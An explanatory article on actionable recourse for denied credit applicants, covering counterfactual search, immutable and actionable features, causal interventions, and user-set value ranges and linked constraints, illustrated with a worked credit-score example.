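# Actionable Recourse for Denied Applicants: Immutable Features, Personal Value Ranges and User-Set Constraints in Counterfactual Search

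## What recourse is and how a counterfactual search works

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse a fixed model's decision by changing inputs they can act on. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) formalized the idea in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, noting that machine learning had not formally studied it. Their main case was lending. An applicant rejected by a credit-scoring model should be able to change its inputs in a way that guarantees approval. Otherwise, they will be denied credit for as long as the lender uses the model. The same concern applies to models that screen job applicants or allocate public benefits.

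A recourse method is a program that searches for such changes and recommends one or more of them. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) brought 27 of these methods into a single test framework, and they warn that the methods' goals differ and sometimes conflict.

The model represents a person as a list of numbers, written x. Each number is the value of a feature, such as income, debt, the number of late payments, or home ownership (1 for yes, 0 for no). A binary classifier, written f, maps this list to one of two answers, here approve or deny. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. In a linear classifier, the type that Ustun and colleagues studied, the score is a weighted sum of the features, so each extra unit of a given feature changes the score by the same amount.

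Consider a small made-up credit score, with money in thousands of dollars:

**points = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years of credit history + 12 if there is a guarantor − 1 × loan amount**

The lender approves anyone with 60 points or more. One applicant earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has three years of credit history. She has no guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not), and she wants to borrow $20,000. Her score is 80 − 30 + 12 + 0 − 20 = 42. She is 18 points short, so the lender turns her down.

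### The nearest counterfactual

Much of the work on recourse builds on *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which argued that people subject to automated decisions should be told how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to differ. In the paper's example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. The counterfactual is the altered version of the applicant's data that the model would approve. For the applicant with 42 points, one counterfactual is the same woman with a debt of $4,000 instead of $10,000, which brings her to exactly 60. The lender can tell her this without explaining how the model works, which was a large part of the proposal's appeal, since nobody can explain millions of interacting parameters to a layperson.

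Any applicant has a great many counterfactuals, so a method needs some way to choose. Wachter and colleagues took the nearest one, which they call the "closest possible world". Their search looks for the profile x′ that minimises

**λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)**

Here f gives a numerical prediction, y′ is the prediction the person wants, and d measures the distance between the altered profile x′ and the real one. The first term penalises predictions far from y′, and the second penalises large changes to the profile. The program solves for x′, then raises λ to give the first term more weight and solves again, repeating until the prediction is close enough to y′.

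For d, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it varies in the training data, and adding up the results. A $5,000 change in income then counts as small if incomes in the data vary a lot. Minimizing this sum also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the resulting statement short. According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026), the closest approved point is still a popular definition in research on the fairness and long-term effects of recourse.

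The formula does not account for what a person is able to do, as an example in the original paper shows. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam (LSAT) scores. They asked what would have to change for a student to receive an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the nearest counterfactual for one Black student was to be white and have an LSAT score of 33.5.

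A counterfactual that changes the student's race is useless as advice, but it is valuable as evidence because it reveals that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish the two uses by time. Contesting a decision aims to change a past decision, while seeking recourse aims to change a future one. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help with both, but warned that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, and that its relevance depends partly on whether the person can alter the variable.

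Even when a search excludes impossible changes, it recommends changes to features, not actions a person can take. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out this gap in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Someone who needs a higher income can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. If the model also counts length of employment, a new job that raises her income also resets her time with the current employer to zero, so she may reach the recommended income and be refused again. If she stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, and a smaller raise than the recommended one may be enough.

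Barocas and colleagues also object to the distance measure. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice for reasons unrelated to her life. The same change can also be harder for some people than for others.

Barocas and colleagues also discuss advice to earn less money, though they thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn such a pattern or be allowed to. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found a case in a model they trained on a public credit dataset. One applicant had a monthly income of $4,100, and the only change to income that would have brought approval was a cut of at least $581. This was a research model, not a lender's, so it does not prove them wrong about the industry, but it shows that a search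 without limits can produce such advice from ordinary data.

Impossible recommendations are common enough to matter. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) ran two existing methods on three consumer credit datasets and checked the recommendations against limits that hold for everybody, such as the fact that gaining two years of account history also makes a person two years older. Depending on the dataset, method and model, between 2.2% and 57.7% of denied applicants got a recommendation that broke at least one limit. Both methods could enforce simple limits on single features, but the violations involved limits that link several features.

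### The problem in symbols

Ustun and colleagues ask a different question from Wachter and colleagues: which of the changes open to this person is the cheapest? They write a change as an action a, a list with one entry per feature, so that x becomes x + a. With the features in the order income, debt, history, guarantor and loan, paying off $6,000 of debt is the action (0, −6, 0, 0, 0). The action set A(x) contains all the changes that the method may recommend to the person with data x. The problem is then:

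**minimise cost(a; x)**
**subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)**

The search looks through A(x), the set of changes that the method may recommend to this person, for the lowest-cost change that would bring approval. If no change in A(x) would bring approval, the problem is infeasible. Ustun and colleagues solve the problem with integer programming, a form of optimisation that can also prove infeasibility.

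Cost is the effort, time or money that a change requires. Ustun and colleagues require that making no change has zero cost and that a larger change costs no less than a smaller one, but they set no other requirements. One of their cost functions uses percentiles, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs more than moving from the 50th to the 55th. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) explains that distance is a poor substitute for cost because the distance between two profiles is usually the same in both directions, whereas spending $500 is easier than saving it.

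A recommended change is valid if it reverses the model's decision. Researchers also report validity as a rate, which *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines as the share of individuals whose counterfactual gets the desired outcome. Validity holds only for the model used in the search. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of an applicant who needs to raise a credit score by 50 points, which can take months. By then the lender may have updated the model, and the new version may reject the same profile. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the changes would get the credit even if the model had since changed. Without such a promise, the definition of recourse assumes that the lender will keep the model fixed.

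A counterfactual is plausible if the resulting profile resembles those of real people in the data. A plausible counterfactual usually requires a larger change than the nearest one because, as *Counterfactual Training* (2026) notes, it has to lie further inside the approved region. It may still be out of the person's reach. Karimi and colleagues describe a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is denied a US visa. Students with a similar record but a different birthplace may well get visas, so a counterfactual that changes the birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it.

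A hard constraint is a limit that the search may never break. A soft constraint is a preference that penalizes some changes without forbidding them. In the formula, hard constraints determine what A(x) contains, and soft constraints affect the cost. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) expresses soft constraints mainly as weights, with a higher weight on a feature that the person finds harder to change. In its experiments, soft constraints did not prevent recommendations that involved a person's least-preferred features, so someone who cannot change a feature at all needs a hard constraint.

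Authors do not always distinguish these terms. Ganesh and colleagues use "recourse" and "counterfactual explanation" interchangeably, and *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) calls the altered profile itself "recourse" if it is permitted, close to the original and different in only a few features.

### The cheapest change for one applicant

To solve the problem for the applicant with 42 points, a method needs a measure of how hard each change is for her. In this example, total difficulty is the change in income divided by 10, plus the change in debt divided by 5, plus the change in the loan divided by 10, plus 1 if she finds a guarantor. Money is in thousands of dollars, and increases and decreases count equally. On this scale, a $10,000 raise is as hard as paying off $5,000 of debt, borrowing $10,000 less or finding a guarantor. Her credit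 history stays at three years, and the other four features can change.

| Change | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earn $9,000 more | 18 | 0.9 |
| Pay off $6,000 of debt | 18 | 1.2 |
| Find a guarantor and earn $3,000 more | 12 + 6 = 18 | 1.3 |
| Borrow $18,000 less | 18 | 1.8 |

The lowest-cost change is $9,000 more income, at a cost of 0.9. Combining changes cannot reduce that cost. One unit of cost yields 20 points through income, 15 through debt, 12 through a guarantor and 10 through a smaller loan, so 18 points require a cost of at least 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9.

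Ustun and colleagues call a list of alternatives like the one in the table a flipset, and they suggest that US lenders include one in the notice they must send to applicants they deny credit. They also note that an applicant can make a listed change and still be denied if something else changes. The applicant who earns $49,000 has exactly the 60 points she needs. If her debt grows by $1,000 in the meantime because nobody told her that debt counts, she falls to 57 and the lender refuses her again.

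The winning answer requires a raise of $9,000, or 22.5% of her pay, which her employer may not intend to grant. In that case she would be better off hearing about the debt option, even though the formula gives it a cost one-third higher. The search could not account for this because the action set put no limit on how much her income could rise.

Recourse methods put three kinds of limits on the changes they can recommend. Frozen features, such as birthplace, keep their current value in every recommendation. Personal ranges restrict a feature to values that a particular applicant can reach, such as salaries up to the highest she could realistically earn. Global rules apply to all applicants, such as a rule against recommending a change of race.

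## Immutable, mutable and actionable features

Someone has to decide which features a recourse method should freeze. Birthplace is an easy case because it can't change. Most inputs to a credit model are harder to classify, because a feature may change without the applicant being able to change it, and because some changes she can't make this month may be possible within three years.

### The classes

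Ustun and colleagues write A_j(x) for the set of changes that a person with data x may make to feature j. The feature is immutable if A_j(x) = {0}, meaning that no change is permitted, and conditionally immutable if this holds for some people but not others. Their example is a yes-or-no feature that records whether someone has a doctorate. An applicant without a doctorate can earn one, so A_j(x) contains both 0 and 1, but an applicant who has one cannot give it up, so A_j(x) = {0}.

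One-directional limits apply the same idea to features with more than two values. *ElliCE* (2026), a recent recourse method, can require that education never falls and that debt never rises, treating both as special cases of a numerical range. Debt can easily rise, but the limit stops the method from advising someone to borrow more, so it reflects a view about good advice rather than what is possible. Ustun and colleagues similarly judge that, although people marry and divorce, a model's designers should not treat marital status as something an applicant could change to get a loan.

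Applicants cannot set their own credit score, but it may rise if they pay their debts regularly. Karimi and colleagues call such features mutable but non-actionable in their survey. Years of credit history are similar, but they increase with the passage of time.

| Class | Changes a method may recommend | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | None, so A_j(x) = {0} | Birthplace |
| Conditionally immutable | None for some people | A doctorate, for someone who has one |
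| One-directional | Only increases, or only decreases | Level of education |
| Mutable but not directly actionable | None directly, but the value can move with time or with other features | Credit score, years of credit history |
| Actionable | Direct changes | Bank balance, loan amount |

The changes a person can make to one feature can also depend on another. In the survey's examples, someone on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit, and a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. A single label per feature cannot express such conditions, but a method can add them to the action set as logical rules.

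The applicant with 42 points can decide for herself to borrow less, and she can pay off debt if she has the money. Her income depends partly on her employer, and a guarantor has to agree to take on the risk. The classification has no class for features whose change requires another person's consent, so a method must either treat them as actionable or prevent the search from changing them.

### How the label depends on time

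Each year of credit history adds 4 points to her score. If nothing else changes and the lender keeps the same model, her score will rise from 42 to 58 in four years and to 62 in five, which is enough to get the loan. If she needs the money this month, her credit history is effectively immutable. She could also wait two years, when she would have 50 points and need a raise of $5,000 instead of the $9,000 she needs today.

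The difficulty scale in the worked example doesn't count time, so a search that could add five years of history would give that change a difficulty of zero and recommend that she come back in five years. A method that treats waiting as an option has to include waiting time in its cost formula.

How hard it is to change a feature differs from person to person. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could qualify for credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his current job. If the raise would take six months of grueling work, he might as well wait. If he needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job immediately, income is the more useful feature to tell him about.

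In the thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) adds time to the cost of recourse and argues that an action's feasibility can vary significantly when time is considered. Beretta also warns that methods that ignore time risk worsening inequality for disadvantaged groups. The experiments use semi-synthetic data, so they illustrate how this could happen, not how often it happens to real borrowers.

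### Who assigns the labels

Researchers usually assign these labels themselves, based on what each feature means, and they do not always agree, even about age. Ustun and colleagues list "age ≥ 50" as immutable, although a 49-year-old will turn 50 within a year. *ElliCE* holds age fixed in an example from German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) use the same dataset in *Algorithmic Recourse* but call age actionable, provided that it only increases. All three choices are defensible, but they lead to different advice.

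We cannot answer such questions from the data, because a table of past applicants shows how people differed from one another when they applied, which is weak evidence of how much any one of them could have changed their own features.

In practice the task would fall largely to the lender. Barocas and colleagues argue that these explanations are supposed to respect the applicant's autonomy, yet they require the lender to judge what is best for her. To judge well, the lender has to learn more about her private life, which reduces her autonomy in another way. The lender also gains power over what she hears, and its interests may differ from hers.

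Beretta describes an alternative called Feature Space Navigator, an interactive tool with no built-in list of permitted changes. Users change feature values and judge for themselves which changes are realistic. This leaves the decision to the person who knows most about her circumstances, although she may not know how changing one feature will affect the others.

### Features that are closed to one person

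A label that is right for most people can still be wrong for a particular applicant. Budde and colleagues separate global actionability, what people in general can act on, from individual actionability, what one person can act on. They write F for the set of actions feasible in general and F_u for the set feasible for person u. F_u always lies inside F, so personal circumstances can only remove options. Income and loan amount are normally actionable, but Budde and colleagues use them as examples of features that should not be treated as open to everyone.

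Suppose the applicant with 42 points already works full time for an employer that has frozen pay, and she wants the $20,000 to buy a van at that price. She can then change neither her income nor the loan amount, although both are on the lender's general list of actionable features. Her easiest remaining option is to pay off $6,000 of debt.

Changes that are feasible one at a time may be impossible together. Someone with $5,000 to spare can reduce her debt or increase her savings by that amount, but not both. Marking both features as actionable does not capture this constraint.

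Budde and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to relying on general labels. Advice that assumes everyone can earn more may make people who cannot seem to have failed personally when the obstacle is structural. Budde and colleagues quote philosophical work by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who suspected that disadvantaged people need recourse most often and have the least time, money and social support to pursue it.

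### Direct and downstream change

So far, each feature has changed by itself, but in practice a change in one feature often causes a change in another. Causal recourse tries to account for this with a structural causal model, which has one equation per feature. Each equation calculates the feature from its direct causes and a background term for everything else that affects it. The causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

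Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera treat an action as an intervention in such a model. The person sets the value of one feature, which replaces that feature's equation, and the other equations continue to operate. In their main example, a home buyer earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model approves him if

**salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000**

He is at $200,000, so the lender turns him down. People in this example save 30% of their salary, so the causal model contains the equation

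**bank balance = 0.3 × salary + background term**

The method takes three steps to work out what a $10,000 raise would do for him:

1. **Abduction:** find his background term from his current data. It is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. **Action:** set his salary to $85,000.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate everything downstream. His balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

His total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. A search that treats the two features as independent misses this option and offers him either a salary of $100,000 or a bank balance of $30,000. The $30,000 balance is closer to his current position, but by the paper's measure it takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise.

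The same example shows how freezing a feature differs from forbidding direct action on it. Suppose the home buyer has nothing to sell and nobody to borrow from, so he cannot add to his savings directly. If a programmer records this by freezing his balance at $25,000, the buyer needs a raise of $25,000, because only his salary can change and none of the raise is counted as savings. If the programmer forbids only direct action on the balance, it can still grow when his salary does, and a raise of $10,000 is enough.

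According to Budde and colleagues, most methods still define what a person can do by limiting the resulting profile. Such limits cannot account for whether a person's savings grow because she sells possessions or because she earns more.

Immutable features need a stricter rule. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera propose that if a feature is immutable, all of its causes must be immutable too, since changing a cause would change the feature indirectly. In their example, birthplace must be immutable because race is. Under this rule, mislabeling a feature as immutable can rule out workable changes. If someone marked the home buyer's bank balance as immutable when it is merely not actionable, the rule would also lock his salary, and he would have no options left.

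Another choice is whether an action replaces a feature's existing causes or adds to them. Suppose the home buyer gets a raise of only $5,000, to $80,000. At that salary he needs a balance of $29,000. In an additive intervention, he keeps saving as before, which brings his balance to $26,500, and a $2,500 gift from his family covers the rest. A hard intervention sets the balance to $29,000 and cuts its link to his salary, so the method would count the full $4,000 increase as effort. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera think it would be unwise to recommend that someone abandon a saving habit, so the additive version suits this case better.

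### The case for interventions

In these examples, ignoring causes makes the advice too demanding, but it can also make the advice fail. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera describe a team that wants a better rice harvest and can choose where to plant. A counterfactual might recommend higher ground. But if every 100 meters of elevation lowers the temperature by 1°C, the move also changes a second input to the model, and the predicted harvest may not improve.

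They prove, setting aside some rare exceptions, that a person who changes exactly the features a counterfactual lists is sure to reach the recommended profile only if none of those features affects any others. Otherwise she generally ends up with a different profile, which the model may or may not approve. A counterfactual therefore gives people a target profile but not the actions that would reach it. They propose searching for the intervention that takes the least effort instead of the nearest profile. Given the correct causal model, this intervention never takes more effort than a feasible and successful action based on a counterfactual, because the search considers that action as well.

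The paper estimates the savings using a causal model of four features in German Credit. In this model, gender is immutable, age can only increase, the credit amount is actionable, and the repayment period is mutable but not actionable. One applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The conventional search recommended waiting until he was 38. The causal search recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period to 22 months. This took 42% less effort by the paper's measure. Across 50 rejected applicants, the conventional recommendations took 39% more effort on average with one type of classifier and 65% more with another.

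These figures depend on the causal model being correct. The researchers fitted its equations to the data with linear regression, then used them to predict the effect of each action. The experiment shows how much effort a correct causal model could save, but it does not test whether real applicants who followed the advice would get the predicted result.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

The main objection to causal recourse is that the true causal model is rarely available, which Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera accept. The survey adds that observational data alone cannot identify either the causal graph or the equations, because different causal models can fit the same applicant data.

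Suppose the 30% estimate is wrong and the home buyer saves only 10% of any extra salary. After a $10,000 raise, his balance is $26,000, his total is $215,000, and the lender refuses him again. The causal advice required less change because it was based on savings he did not make. The advice to reach a balance of $30,000 would still have worked, provided his salary stayed the same.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera reply that the objection applies to any method that recommends actions in the real world. A search that treats features as independent also makes a causal assumption, that changing one feature leaves all the others alone, which is usually false. This is a good reply to the view that ignoring causes is neutral, but it does not show that a badly estimated causal model is better than none. Advice that assumes independence may fail if a change has side effects that hurt the applicant, but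 if the side effects help her, the advice still works and just tells her to change more than she needs to.

Some researchers estimate the missing causal model from data. Duong, Li and Xu (2021), in *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models*, say that a full causal graph is often impractical to obtain. They estimate the equations with LiNGAM, which infers causal relations from the non-Gaussian shape of the data, and they penalize counterfactuals that depart from those equations. In their example, education causes occupation, so a loan applicant cannot feasibly change occupation without changing education. This is too strict as a general rule, because a causal link that holds on average does not establish what one applicant can do, and many people change occupations without getting another qualification.

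*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) assumes that a structural causal model exists but is unknown, and takes a probabilistic approach. This reflects the uncertainty more accurately, but an applicant who acts on the advice has only a chance of approval.

Even a perfect causal model would not determine which actions are available to an applicant. It could predict the effects of a raise, but not whether the applicant can get one. According to the survey, feasible actions depend on the individual and the context, and the causal model does not restrict them. A recourse method therefore needs information about both the effects of actions and their feasibility. As of 2020, when the survey reviewed more than 50 papers, the great majority still searched for counterfactual profiles rather than interventions.

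### From features to real actions

Barocas and colleagues pointed out a gap between features and actions, and it remains even with better labels, because a single action such as taking a course or changing jobs may change several features at once. Suppose the applicant with 42 points can get her $9,000 raise only by taking a course, and she borrows $4,000 to pay for it. The raise adds 18 points and the new debt subtracts 12, so she ends up with 48 and the lender refuses her again.

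An applicant can also follow the same recommendation in very different ways. She could cut her recorded debt by $6,000 by selling her car or borrowing the money from a relative who does not report loans. In the second case she still owes as much as before. Barocas and colleagues regard such "gaming" as a special case of the mismatch between features and actions, because the applicant changed the feature in a different way from the one the lender had in mind.

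Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera assume that each real action corresponds to an intervention on one feature, and they leave actions that affect several features to later work. Naggita, Walter and Blum (2024), in *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*, model the actions themselves. In the settings they consider, each action gives the person a set of capabilities and has a weight for how demanding it is. The method looks for the group of actions with the lowest total weight that together supply everything she lacks, which is a weighted set cover problem. For example, if a lender required a steady income, lower debt and a better payment record, a permanent contract might provide the first and a debt-management program the other two.

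When one action changes many features, the plan that leaves the applicant with the least to do may lead to a profile far from her current one. A search for the nearest profile, or for the fewest changed features, could then reject that plan, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of how complicated a plan is to carry out.

To recommend whole actions, a lender would need to know how a debt-management program or a new job typically changes an applicant's file, and in what order the changes appear. Its records of past applications may not contain that information, since they show applicants' finances at the time they applied but not what they did to get there.

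## Personal ranges for numbers and categories

Marking income as actionable lets a search recommend any income at all, which is how the applicant with 42 points ended up with advice to earn $9,000 more. A personal range adds the missing limit. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, define it through a set of allowed values W_i for each feature i:

- For a continuous feature, W_i is an interval with a minimum and a maximum.
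- For a categorical feature, W_i is a list of allowed categories.
- For a frozen feature, W_i contains only the current value x_i.

The search may combine any allowed value of one feature with any allowed value of another. A change a_i to feature i is allowed only if the new value, x_i + a_i, lies in W_i, the person's set of allowed values. The paper's example is someone who earns $10,000. Advice to earn $900,000 is no use if they cannot do it, so a suitable range might be $10,000 to $15,000.

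Sharma and colleagues also ran their search with and without ranges on a neural network they trained on 768 medical records to predict diabetes risk from eight features. One person at high predicted risk had a body mass index of 35.3 and a glucose level of 115. Without ranges, the search lowered the body mass index to 10.1, well below the underweight threshold of 18.5. With ranges, it left the body mass index alone and lowered glucose to 71. The impossible drop in body mass index was smaller in raw numbers, about 25 units against 44, so a search that considers only the size of a change would not rule it out. For a second person, the search without ranges raised age from 34 to 44.

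These are two hand-picked cases, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is.

### Ranges for the applicant with 42 points

Suppose the applicant expects a raise of at most $4,000 and can pay off at most $3,000 of her debt. She needs to borrow at least $15,000, and nobody will act as her guarantor. Money is in thousands of dollars, as before.

| Feature | Now | Range | Most points she can gain | Points per unit of cost |
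|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 to 44 | 8 | 20 |
| Debt | 10 | 7 to 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Loan amount | 20 | 15 to 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Guarantor | No | No | 0 | – |
| Years of credit history | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |

She needs 18 points, but the $9,000 raise and paying off $6,000 of debt are both now out of range. Changing any two features isn't enough either, since income and debt together yield only 17 points.

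The lowest-cost plan uses the features in descending order of points per unit of cost. A $4,000 raise adds 8 points at a cost of 0.4, paying off $3,000 of debt adds 9 points at a cost of 0.6, and borrowing $1,000 less adds the last point at a cost of 0.1. The ranges increase the total cost from 0.9 to 1.1, and she now has to make three changes instead of one.

This plan takes income and debt to the ends of their ranges. That is typical when the score and the cost are both simple sums, because a plan then minimizes cost by exhausting the feature with the lowest cost per point before changing the next. Small errors in the bounds can therefore change the outcome. If her raise turns out to be $3,500, she finishes with 59 points and the lender refuses her again.

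### Whole numbers and categories

An interval includes fractions that a feature counted in whole units can't take. Suppose the applicant's brother might act as guarantor after all. The lender's data records a guarantor as 0 or 1, but a search that treats the feature as an ordinary number can pick a value in between. Once income and debt have reached their limits, she is still one point short. The search can supply that point by setting the guarantor feature to one-twelfth, at a cost of 0.083, which is lower than the 0.1 for borrowing $1,000 less.

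The search has to be limited to whole values from the start, because rounding afterwards does not fix the recommendation. If the program rounds the number of guarantors down to zero, she has 59 points and no loan. If it rounds up to one, she gets the loan, but the plan has a cost of 2.0 when one with a cost of 1.1 was available. In an example from Kothari and colleagues, the number of accounts must be a whole number no greater than 10, so someone with four accounts can change that feature only by a whole number from −4 to +6.

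Categories need a different rule. Many models store a category in one-hot form, with a yes-or-no column for each option and a 1 in exactly one of them. A search that changes the columns independently can produce an applicant who is both married and single, or neither. Kothari and colleagues prevent this by requiring each column to be 0 or 1 and the columns to add up to 1.

Every counterfactual must have a valid encoding, and a personal list further restricts which categories it can use. For example, a housing feature might have the options of renting, owning and living with family. A tenant who could move in with her parents but could not buy a home has the list {renting, living with family}. The search could not suggest owning to her, even if the model scored owners highest.

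### Rules that link features

Some limits involve two or more features at once. Schleich, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *GeCo*, a system that searches for counterfactuals fast enough for interactive use, provide a small language for writing them. They call it PLAF, for plausibility and feasibility. In this language, x stands for the person's current data and x_cf for the counterfactual. Three rules might look like this:

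```
PLAF x_cf.income <= 44
PLAF x_cf.age >= x.age
PLAF IF x_cf.education > x.education THEN x_cf.age > x.age + 4
```

The first line is a personal range. The second applies to everyone, but its range depends on the person's age, which the program fills in. The third, which Schleich and colleagues adapted from earlier work on causal constraints, links education and age. For a 22-year-old, any recommendation with a higher level of education must also have an age above 26.

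The usefulness of a rule like the third depends on the number in it. Schleich and colleagues show a recommendation for a 49-year-old woman with a school education who works 16 hours a week. For one model, the system recommended a master's degree and an age of 53. Four years is very little time to get from school to a master's, but the rule requires the same four years whether education rises by one step or several. Schleich and colleagues note that a user who finds the change infeasible can revise the rules and run the search again.

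PLAF's one restriction on linked rules is that they can't be circular. For example, if a rule sets a limit on age that depends on education, another rule can't make education depend on age. This lets the program apply the rules in order and adjust each feature once, instead of generating random profiles and discarding those that break a rule.

A second command, GROUP, uses data to tie features together. If an analyst groups education and income, the search considers only pairs of values that occur together in a database of past cases. The command also handles one-hot columns, because only valid combinations appear in the data. Grouping is convenient, but it can be too strict for an unusual person. If an applicant's employer would pay her $49,000 without a degree, the search could not recommend that combination unless someone in the database had it.

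### Changes that are possible only one at a time

Setting a separate range for each feature treats every combination of values within those ranges as reachable, but the applicant may not be able to afford every combination. Paying off debt takes cash, and so does borrowing less for the same purchase, because she has to cover the difference herself. Her plan needs $3,000 for the debt and $1,000 for the purchase. If she has only $3,000 in savings, she can make either change but not both. The best she can do is put all the savings toward the debt, which leaves her at 59 points.

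She could try to avoid the problem by choosing ranges that are safe in combination. Say she has $4,000 and splits it evenly, setting ranges of at least 8 for debt and at least 18 for the loan. She can then gain 8 points from income, 6 from debt and 2 from the loan, which brings her total to 58. The search finds no plan that works, even though $3,000 for debt and $1,000 for the loan would have got her approved. To choose the right split, she would need to know which plan works before running the search.

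A linked rule removes the guesswork. Her debt and the new loan add up to 30 today, and $4,000 of savings can bring the sum down to 26 at the lowest. In the style of PLAF:

```
PLAF x_cf.debt >= 26 - x_cf.loan
```

With this rule and her original ranges, the search can find the split by itself.

Leaving out limits that link features can hide a large share of the people who have no way to get approved. Kothari and colleagues trained a linear model on HELOC, a public dataset about home equity credit. When they enforced only direction and whole-number limits, about 99% of the people the model denied appeared to have some way to reverse the decision, but 22.2% had none once they enforced all the limits, including those that link features. These limits applied to every applicant, so adding personal constraints such as a savings budget could only increase the 22.2% figure.

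### Where the bounds come from

The ranges usually come from one of three sources, and the easiest to use is the data. By default, GeCo allows any value that appears for a feature in its database, which may be the training set or a record of past customers. This rules out some absurd values without anyone having to set limits. But if past customers earned anywhere from $15,000 to $250,000, that range doesn't show what one applicant could earn next year.

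A search can also miss good options by staying too close to the data. Schleich and colleagues tested two methods that relied on complete profiles of real people in the dataset. On Adult, a set of 1994 US census records, these methods found no counterfactual in 2.1% of cases because no one in the data both had the desired outcome and satisfied the rules. GeCo takes values from the same data but can recombine them, and it found a counterfactual every time.

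Experts can set bounds that cannot be learned from the data. For the woman who worked 16 hours a week, Schleich and colleagues capped working time at 60 hours because they thought more would be unrealistic. That limit is sensible for people in general, but it is nearly four times her current hours, and nothing suggests that she could work close to that much. GeCo depends on a domain expert to write its rules, although Schleich and colleagues hope to derive some automatically from patterns in databases.

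The third source is the applicant, who knows whether her employer has frozen pay and how much she has saved. Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, present a method that lets each user list the features she is willing to change and set a lower and upper bound for each. Suffian and colleagues also expect that credit managers could set precise bounds from experience. An experienced manager may well judge better than the applicant how long a debt takes to clear, but can't see the applicant's savings or family obligations.

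When UFCE changes two or three features together, it narrows the user's ranges to fit the values of similar people the model approves. If an applicant sets her highest possible income at $60,000 but similar approved applicants earn at most $52,000, the search stops at $52,000.

Many methods still don't use personal bounds. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* defines actionability by which features are frozen and which directions the others may change in, which would let the applicant's income rise without limit.

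### How wide to make a range

Loose ranges allow drastic recommendations. Sharma and colleagues set a range for weekly working hours when they ran CERTIFAI on the Adult data. For one person who already worked 50 hours a week in local government, one of the two recommendations was to move to the private sector and work 70 hours, which was within the range.

Tight bounds cause the opposite error. The next table varies only the highest income the applicant thinks she can reach.

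| Highest income | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $49,000 or more | Earn $9,000 more | 0.9 |
| $44,000 | Earn $4,000 more, pay off $3,000 of debt, borrow $1,000 less | 1.1 |
| $42,000 | Earn $2,000 more, pay off $3,000 of debt, borrow $5,000 less | 1.3 |
| $41,000 | None: she reaches 58 points at most | – |

If she could earn $44,000 but cautiously answers $41,000, the search reports that no change is enough, and she may give up on a loan she could have had. If she optimistically answers $49,000, it recommends waiting for a raise she will never get. The output presents either result as certain, so neither mistake is visible.

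The better choice of constraints depends on what the result is for. Kothari and colleagues recommend using only inherent constraints when claiming that a model leaves someone no way to change its decision. These constraints hold for everyone, and nobody could reasonably dispute them. If no change works under them, none will work under tighter constraints. But a person who has options under the inherent constraints may have none in real life, so passing such a test does not prove that a model is safe.

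For advice to one applicant, personal ranges are clearly better, because the inherent constraints would allow the $9,000 raise. If the search fails, the lender should recheck her ranges before telling her that nothing works. In the last row of the table, the lender could point out that an income of $42,000 would be enough and ask whether she could reach it. Similarly, when people disagree about the limits, Kothari and colleagues suggest rerunning the search with only the constraints that everyone accepts to see whether the disagreement changes the answer.

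### Testing user-defined ranges

Budde and colleagues note that many recourse methods can encode individual users' limits, but that earlier work rarely examined how those limits affect the other goals of recourse. The UFCE experiments are useful because they vary the width of the ranges directly.

UFCE has three versions, which change one, two or three features at a time. The first searches a feature's range for a value that reverses the decision. The other two change one feature within its range and use the data to predict matching values for the features changed with it. The predicted values must also fall within the user's ranges. Both versions favor combinations of features that carry information about each other.

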